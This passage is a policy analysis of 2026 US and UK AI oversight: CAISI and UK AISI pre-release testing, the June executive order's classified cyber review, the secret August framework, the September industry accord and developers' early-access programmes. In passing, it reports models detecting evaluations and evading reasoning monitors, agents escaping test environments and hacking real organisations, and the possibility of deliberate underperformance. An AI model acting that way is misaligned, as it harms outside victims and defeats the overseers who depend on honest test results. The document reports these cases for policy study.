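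Published results also reach others whose opinion matters to a developer, such as customers and foreign governments. In April 2026 UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said this had attracted interest from other countries. System cards can publicise findings too. Transformer reported that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers decide what their cards include, so CAISI may have contributed more than the cards show.

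Developers can also learn what to prepare for by looking at which tests the institutes choose. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks and the first to come out of its partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge a model's risks, so a developer that wants to sell to those agencies has a reason to run the test first. Daws's *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026) reported that UK AISI published technical guidance that same month on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. CAISI has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

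If a test is public, a developer can train a model to get a reassuring score on it without making the model any safer in other situations. This is a good reason for the institutes to use private tests as well, as they did with Kimi K3.

Officials with stronger powers can also use the test results, but they may ignore them. CAISI seems to have tested Fable a few days before export controls took the model offline. Transformer concluded that the evaluation had little effect on the decision to impose them, and attributed that decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

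### The pause in CAISI's publications

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of frontier models. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some people in the administration thought that the June 2026 order assigned a new group work that CAISI already did.

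The pause drew criticism from within the president's party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, raised the reports with Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in a letter on June 26 (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). His office presented publication as a way to keep America competitive (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

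CAISI continued to publish some of its work. On July 17 it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the Chinese model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released roughly six months before it. The assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later, and NIST's list of updates has a later entry on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. CAISI was also still issuing technical guidance, so the Associated Press was too broad when it reported in November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

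The public no longer gets separate assessments of American models. In December 2024, the US and British institutes published one of OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises their findings in each area. But since the start of 2025, every assessment of a named model on NIST's list has been of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. The June instruction therefore seems to have reinforced an existing pattern more than it created a new one.

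CAISI's published work on Chinese models may also have narrowed. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department about reports that CAISI had stopped including findings on content manipulation. He argued that this left the government less able to assess those models.

The lack of published results on American models makes reputation a weaker source of pressure. Customers and outside researchers depend largely on what a developer chooses to disclose about CAISI's findings on its new model. Companies may share more with testers who keep findings confidential, and a detailed report could help attackers. These are reasonable arguments for some secrecy, but they are not very persuasive against publishing a general summary like the one for o1.

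### UK AISI's capacity and record

UK AISI, created in 2023, is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times that. UK AISI also had more than three times as many staff.

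Many of those staff came from OpenAI and Google. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with recruiting top technical talent into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. It also counts ten other countries with similar organisations. UK AISI has close links to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

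CAISI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. But its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head. Chris Fall was running it by May, and in November the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader.

UK AISI publishes much more about frontier models in general. AISI says its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems. In 2026, AISI compared leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as frontier closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government that wants to restrict a dangerous closed model can use this estimate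 to judge how soon people could download a similar one.

In August 2026, UK AISI also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cybersecurity tests. The agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), and the institute changed its testing procedures afterwards.

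All this work depends on companies that are free to refuse. UK AISI has partnerships with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, but in September 2026 reports emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let it test their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

### The limits of pre-release testing

OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded in 2025 that a long collaboration finds more than a single test, but institutes often have little time. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. The report on Kimi K3 came out one week after its release, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited evaluators to selected tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. The 30 days allowed under the June 2026 order should be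 enough to run a standard set of benchmarks, but UK AISI and OpenAI spent about three months finding and fixing weaknesses in the biological safeguards.

The quality of the access also depends on the developer. In 2025 the companies chose to give the institutes internal documents and models without safeguards, but a company could offer less next time without breaking any law. Testers with this much access find flaws that an ordinary attacker would probably miss, as OpenAI said of some of UK AISI's findings. The number of flaws in a report is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a product is.

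Funding limits how much CAISI can test. Each attempt on the simulated company network can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluators gave Kimi K3 ten attempts. A draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million for CAISI. Lawmakers then sought more money through a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, but Transformer reported in July that a House spending rule capped the amount at $20 million. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI to lead federal testing as part of a single national regime.

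Some models show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated, which may be the hardest problem to solve with time or money. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more of these signs in that model. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

This is most troubling for tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent breaks rules when it has the chance. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and then act differently with customers. Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because a model cannot complete a difficult hacking task just by recognising it as a test, although it could deliberately do badly. Evaluators can try to make tests more like ordinary use, but more realistic tests may need stricter containment, since UK AISI's agents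 acted against real people during a supposedly routine exercise.

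## How the US pre-release review works

CAISI's agreements allow tests for many kinds of danger, on any timetable the developer accepts. The June 2026 order added a narrower process that tests only how well a model can hack. The test is classified, an official at an intelligence agency makes the decision, and the government gets at most 30 days of early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift of focus from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

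A model that could help someone make a toxin but is poor at hacking therefore falls outside the order. CAISI may still test it if the developer agrees.

### The text of the order

Most of the order is about defending computers, which partly explains the review. Section 2 gives the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the job of getting better defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to operators of critical infrastructure and to government bodies at the federal, state and local levels. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The government wants to know how dangerous a new model would be in an attacker's hands, but it also wants defenders to have the model first.

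Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to design the review: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) and the homeland security secretary. The secretary of war had to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the homeland security secretary through the director of CISA. All three also had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary.

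BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found that the May draft called for consulting the director of NIST directly, while the signed order goes through the commerce secretary. The change gave the secretary, Howard Lutnick, a formal role in the consultation but no power to decide anything. The order never mentions CAISI, which had more experience testing frontier models than any other civilian government office.

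Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which it becomes a covered frontier model. Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will receive it early. Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing.

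Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and names the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The computer-crime statute generally requires a deliberate intrusion, so it would be hard to apply to a developer whose own agent escaped from a test.

Section 5, which looks like the standard ending of an executive order, has two clauses that affect the review. One preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The other prevents anyone from using the order to claim a right against the government in court.

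### One model's path through the review

Suppose a developer is training a model that seems much better than its predecessor at finding software flaws. The developer plans to release the model to a few trusted partners on October 1 and to the public on November 15.

The developer first decides whether to ask the government if the model is covered. The order doesn't require it to ask. Officials could test a model already on sale without anyone's help, but they need the developer's cooperation to test one that exists only on the developer's servers.

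The order allows the developer to ask during the model's development. An early answer makes planning easier, but it may go out of date because further training or access to new tools could improve the model's hacking ability. The order has no rule for deciding when a revised model needs to be assessed again.

The next step is the benchmark, which is classified, so nobody outside the process can tell how closely it resembles the public tests that CAISI and UK AISI ran on Kimi K3. When the administration announced in August that the tests were ready, an official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the developer might receive a full report,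 a score or only a yes or no.

The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the military. The order is slightly unclear about what the director decides, because the words "such a determination" follow a clause about setting the threshold. On a strict reading, the director chooses the threshold. But the order names nobody else to apply it to a particular model, so the director presumably does both.

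If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. In the White House's official text, this period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". In the example, the access period would start on September 1 at the earliest and end on October 1, when the partners get the model. The public would get it six weeks later.

Many reports give a different date. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, described the 30 days as coming before public release. The government's access would then begin on October 16, two weeks after the partners received the model. Under the actual text, officials can have it 75 days before the public does. The word "other" in that text also suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model.

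The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and general release. It also doesn't cover a developer releasing a covered model to everyone without giving partners access first. The 30 days would then presumably run before public release, but the order contains no such rule.

The 30-day limit applies only to access to covered models, and officials have to test a model before they know whether it is covered. The order sets no deadline for that earlier stage, so a developer that asks in July whether its model is covered and gets an answer in late August has spent weeks on the process before the 30 days begin. Developers have some control over the timing, because the period depends on the date when they plan to release the model to partners, and the order gives officials no power to extend it.

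Some industry officials wanted a limit of 14 days, according to BGR. The 30-day version was optional, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for it, and to prepare for the classified benchmark. The law firm also thought the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

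### What the order leaves open

The most obvious gap is the threshold, which developers can't look up and may learn only if officials think it appropriate. Keeping the test itself secret makes some sense, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and avoid designation. But a developer needs to know roughly how good at hacking a model can be before the government designates it. Otherwise, the developer has to guess or ask about every model it trains.

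The order also sets no consequence for a bad result. Suppose the benchmark shows that the imaginary model can break into a bank without help. Officials may tell the developer, study the model for up to 30 days and help choose its first users. The order does not let them demand a fix or delay the release, and a developer could ignore their advice without violating the order.

But officials might have other ways to respond, because Section 5 leaves their existing powers intact. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. A developer with an alarming test result would therefore have to consider what the Commerce Department might do as well as what the order allows, and it couldn't predict the department's response from the order.

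The NSA director doesn't have to explain a designation, and developers have no right to appeal it. A developer that thinks the benchmark gave the wrong result for its model can complain only to the officials who made the decision.

A developer would find it difficult to challenge a designation in court. The clause on enforceable rights prevents it from suing for a breach of the order, though it keeps its rights under other laws. American courts can review many agency decisions, but they usually require a final decision with legal consequences. A designation that leaves the developer free to release its model has no such consequences formally, so a judge could well refuse to hear the case. A developer that was afraid to release its model might lose months of sales and still be unable to show that the government had ordered anything.

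The framework for developers was the obvious place to fill these gaps. The order didn't make it classified, and people outside the process expected to read it.

### The August framework

The framework was due on Saturday, August 1. The following Monday, a White House official said that it "was complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about next steps were under way, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent edits in late July. Rozen reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and the company's coming models.

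On August 4 the White House held staff-level briefings for companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's sources, and Google reportedly did too. Semafor reported that even the largest developers had not seen the details beforehand. This is consistent with the earlier report about the draft if officials changed the text after receiving the edits, or if the draft left out the details. Forlini was not sure that the version presented at the briefings was final.

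Little is known about the framework's contents. The order required it to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, guard against theft by insiders, and limit what officials could do with a model and whom they could tell about it. Semafor reported that people expected the rest to resemble the evaluations already taking place.

Those evaluations had gone ahead all summer without a framework. Forlini recounts that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. At least two large developers were therefore cooperating before they knew what the rules would be, and the August document was probably mostly a record of existing practice.

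The briefings also covered open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, whose sources did not elaborate. These models are hard to release in stages. A company that runs a model on its own servers can give a few partners early access and cut off any that misuse it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the developer nor the government can take them back. The review would then be the last chance to make changes, so testers might find 30 days very short. Developers of open models might reasonably worry that officials would press them never to publish.

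### Why the White House kept it private

Officials told the companies on August 4 that the government would not release the framework. They gave no public reason, and the White House declined to comment to Axios. The day before, an official had said that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Forlini wrote that the reason might be national security, or that the administration might not want input from outside researchers and experts, but could not establish which.

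The White House was within its rights to withhold the framework, because the order does not require publication. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark and perhaps the threshold, but a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. A hostile government would gain little from knowing how many days the NSA director has to answer a developer, or whether a developer can ask for a second test. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the administration told the companies it would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, so it evidently thought the process was presentable.

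Industry objected that companies left out of the briefing might stay out of the review because they didn't know enough about it, Semafor reported. Smaller developers are the most likely to be in this position, although a few did attend. A start-up would have to decide whether to submit its model without knowing who would handle it, what they could do with it or how long the process would take. The large developers had commented on a draft, attended a briefing and been in contact with the testers for months. The secrecy therefore gave them an advantage in a process that was supposed to be open to any developer.

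It also weakens the review, because the government most needs to hear from developers it doesn't already know. Google and OpenAI would probably have shared their models anyway.

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, objected to the uncertainty in an August 3 letter to the administration about its restrictions on advanced models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, presents the letter as a response to "haphazard" treatment of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The senators wanted a reply within 30 days. They argued that companies and their customers needed to understand the rules, and that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework", as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

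The letter from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand went to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, but not to the NSA director, who makes the designations. The five senators behind it, including the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, evidently thought that someone other than the NSA director was making the important decisions.

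Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The combination is odd. People sometimes accept secret rules when a court or congressional committee can check how officials apply them, and voluntary rules when they can read them and judge who is following them. Under this framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that claims to take part is complying, or even what complying would involve. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* reports a related complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation that the public could not know what standards the companies had to meet.

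The White House had still not released the framework on September 9, when Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a public appeal for it. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) praised the administration's efforts on AI but said the framework "must be public". The signatories asked only for the terms on which the government reviews a model, not for the benchmark.

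### The September order and the accord

Three weeks later, on September 29, the administration turned to the companies' own safeguards. Trump signed an executive order and an agreement with six companies. The two documents are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "super intelligence".

The executive order covers only official vocabulary, including CAISI's new name. Trump also asked Congress to write "super intelligence" into law, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). In technical usage, superintelligence ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human, but an agency's "super intelligence" policy may now concern a simple chatbot.

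The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page safety agreement, followed by a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although it had attended the August briefing and has a testing agreement with CAISI.

The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino sets them out:

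- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
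- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

The accord covers more risks than the June 2026 order, including biological and chemical threats and a model's alignment. It also covers training and continued use, whereas the June order concentrates on the period before release. But the government has no role in the checking. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish them or show them to officials.

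The line about unintended hacking responds to actual incidents. Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from safety staff could help in a case like that, but it would help less at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg, the founder, controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

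The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Zuckerberg also said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). David Sacks, whose opposition had helped delay the June order, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with either view. It says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and commits the companies to them in the meantime.

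### Whether anyone can enforce the accord

The accord has no penalties, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that never hires an outside auditor could face criticism from the other five signatories and from Trump.

Other laws might make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken public promises as deception, and it could easily pursue a company that advertised outside audits but never had any. Most other cases would be hard to prove because the accord's wording is general, and a company could argue about what counts as an adequate control or an independent auditor. Investors could also sue a listed company that misled them about its safeguards. Both routes punish false statements, so a company that openly abandoned the accord would face little risk from either.

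The regular meetings carry a legal risk for the companies. If rivals agree on how quickly to release their models, antitrust authorities may call it collusion even when the purpose is safety. A signed accord with the president does not exempt them, and the antitrust defence in the Defense Production Act applies only if the government follows the statute's procedure. Companies worried about antitrust law will probably keep to uncontroversial subjects, such as how to contain an agent during a test, and avoid the more useful question of when they should all slow down.

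The accord may still change what companies do. Safety staff could cite a document that their chief executive or president has signed, and a future regulator or court could apply a standard that the industry has accepted as reasonable. The third layer could also create steady business for outside evaluators, whose methods other companies might then adopt.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

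The task force's members connect it to the June review and the accord. Bessent is one of the three officials responsible for designing the review. Clayton has no role under the June order, but as director of national intelligence he coordinates the agencies that collect intelligence, including the NSA. The FTC is the agency best placed to act if a company lies about its safeguards. The task force has no new legal powers, because a president can coordinate agencies but cannot give them authority that Congress has withheld.

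The force is supposed to consult more widely than the White House did in August. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Several of those groups had been asking to see the framework for the previous two months.

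The force has a 120-day term, which would end in early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. It was about halfway through in early December. A Democratic Congress will have taken office before the term ends, and its committees can ask Clayton and his colleagues to testify about whatever they recommend.

Its most useful product could be the protocol it plans for reporting incidents. In the summer of 2026, each developer decided for itself when and how fully to disclose that its models had broken into someone else's systems. A common protocol could settle what counts as an incident, how soon a company must report it and whom to tell first. The victims of a break-in have a strong claim to be told before the public. Without a statute, companies could still ignore the protocol, but staying silent without explanation would look worse once the industry had agreed on a deadline.

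### An industry self-regulator

The administration had already considered a self-regulatory organisation of AI companies in its draft order, as an option between a voluntary accord and a government agency. Clayton knows this model well. As *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (Combs, 2026) notes, he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC supervises the best-known American example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

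FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. It can fine or expel its members. Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and courts can review the SEC's decisions.

An AI version would have some advantages. It could update its rules faster than Congress can pass a bill. The companies understand their systems better than any agency does, and they could pay for enough testers, which Congress has not done for CAISI. They also have a reason to watch one another, because a disaster at one could bring strict regulation on them all.

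So far the accord has only the private part of this arrangement. No law makes a developer join, nobody can expel a member, and no agency approves the standards the companies write for themselves. A company that finds the rules too expensive can leave and keep selling its models. Trump could set up an organisation by executive order and encourage companies to join, but compulsory membership would almost certainly need an act of Congress. If lawmakers were willing to pass one, they would also have to decide whether it should assign the tests to a private body or to CAISI.

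## Who gets a new model first

Under the June 2026 order, trusted partners receive a covered frontier model after the government and before the public. The weeks before public release are valuable because a model that can break into software can also find the flaws that need fixing. A bank with early access can repair its systems before criminals have an equally capable tool, and government agencies can learn what attackers will soon be able to do.

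Early access also gives companies a commercial advantage. A security company with an unreleased model can sell a service its rivals can't yet match, and a software company can start building products around the model before its competitors have tried it. Until the summer of 2026, AI developers decided for themselves who got early access.

### The developers' own lists

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, because it thought Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had reached five million times without catching it.

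The eleven outside launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for all participants' use.

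On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a fairly clear criterion for partners: a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. Anthropic planned the expansion after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government.

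OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, began in May with several levels of access. The highest level included GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialised work under controlled conditions. According to CyberScoop, the company had earlier argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named 16 partners, ranging from consultancies such as Accenture and PwC to security companies such as Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, while Daybreak Red is for closely supervised jobs such as penetration testing, in which experts attack a customer's systems with permission. Depending on the job, OpenAI's safeguards can include identity checks, agreed limits on what a partner may test, and logs of what it does. Partners use the models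 for their customers but can't pass on their access.

A company that wants to join fills in a form, and OpenAI contacts it if its work is "a good fit", a much vaguer criterion than Anthropic's. But OpenAI has tried to reach defenders with little money. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports a six-month programme of subsidised access, training and support that gives them priority. IT Pro reported that more than 30 open-source projects, including the programming language Python, agreed to join a related effort to fix flaws.

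Both developers had a financial interest in who got access. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and both developers often admitted large business customers. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were partners in both programmes, which gave them a lead over smaller security companies that were in neither.

A developer that keeps such a list also makes it easier for the government to intervene. Officials can ask to see the names, then comment on them, and eventually expect the developer to wait for their answer. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI and the government went through all of these steps in about a month.

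### GPT-5.6 day by day

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials in late May, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release, but didn't expect the government to approve each customer or the launch to be limited to about 20 of them. On June 12, while these talks were under way, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

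On June 24, Altman told OpenAI staff that the new model would go first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (The Information, *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model Over Security Concerns*, 2026). He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

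The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office raised national security concerns about GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model. A source told CNN's Gold that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

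The preview opened on Friday, June 26. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This sounds milder than Altman's memo. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report OpenAI's account that it sent names to the government and received feedback. If OpenAI dropped every name that officials objected to, the government was in effect approving the customers. OpenAI did not disclose the names, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes, so outsiders can't tell whether officials turned anyone away.

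OpenAI said it had agreed because a short preview was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from ordinary users, foreign partners and people who defend computer networks. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day.

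OpenAI had some safety reasons of its own to be careful. In its tests on two web browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below its "Critical" threshold for hacking. But OpenAI warned that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. Still, Altman's comment suggests the company wouldn't have limited access this severely without the request.

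The restriction also covered Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions. Both had improved at hacking, so officials had some reason to include them, but the decision kept everyday business customers waiting.

The policy divided Trump's allies in the technology industry. David Sacks wrote that America had chosen to win the AI race by being pro-innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Meanwhile, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions.

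OpenAI announced the launch date for GPT 5.6 late on July 7. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given the company a "green light". A White House official disputed the report, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released all three versions to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

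As the official said, the law did not require OpenAI to get permission. But the company postponed a launch it wanted, let officials vet its first customers, and released the model when the government was reportedly satisfied.

### The July report and the clearinghouse

On July 17, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that this was becoming the normal procedure. Two people familiar with the matter said that officials were now deciding which organisations could use the latest models. One person said that the government would have to explicitly approve the names of selected partners for future releases. Anthropic and OpenAI would still run Glasswing and Daybreak, but would not have the final say over who joined.

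The White House repeated to CNBC that it does not approve releases. The June order lets officials help choose trusted partners, but only in collaboration with the developer.

CNBC also reported on Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had launched that week. One anonymous source said that it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. The published documents describe a different role. According to Inside Privacy, the order directed the treasury secretary to form the clearinghouse with companies that volunteer, so that they and the government could coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The White House announcement (2026) describes Gold Eagle as receiving reports of flaws, ranking them and helping organisations to patch them, and does not mention approving access to models.

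The claim about Gold Eagle comes from a single person, who may still be right. The clearinghouse is supposed to reduce duplicate scanning, and officials who decide who should scan which software could easily end up deciding who gets the best scanner. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) treats government control as established but relies on CNBC's sources.

The companies' later actions only partly fit the report. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, it limited the model to American organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to admit more. But in its August announcement about Daybreak, OpenAI described "approved" partners without mentioning any government role. OpenAI may have cleared the names with the government privately, or the government may have been vetting only some of the lists.

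### Britain loses and regains early access

Unlike most trusted partners, UK AISI wanted the models in order to test them. It tested Mythos Preview in April and, according to Quartz (2026), examined Mythos 5 before its June launch. Anthropic then left it out of testing for Mythos 5.1. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

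*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic's decision to skip UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1 raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that withholding one model might not amount to a policy.

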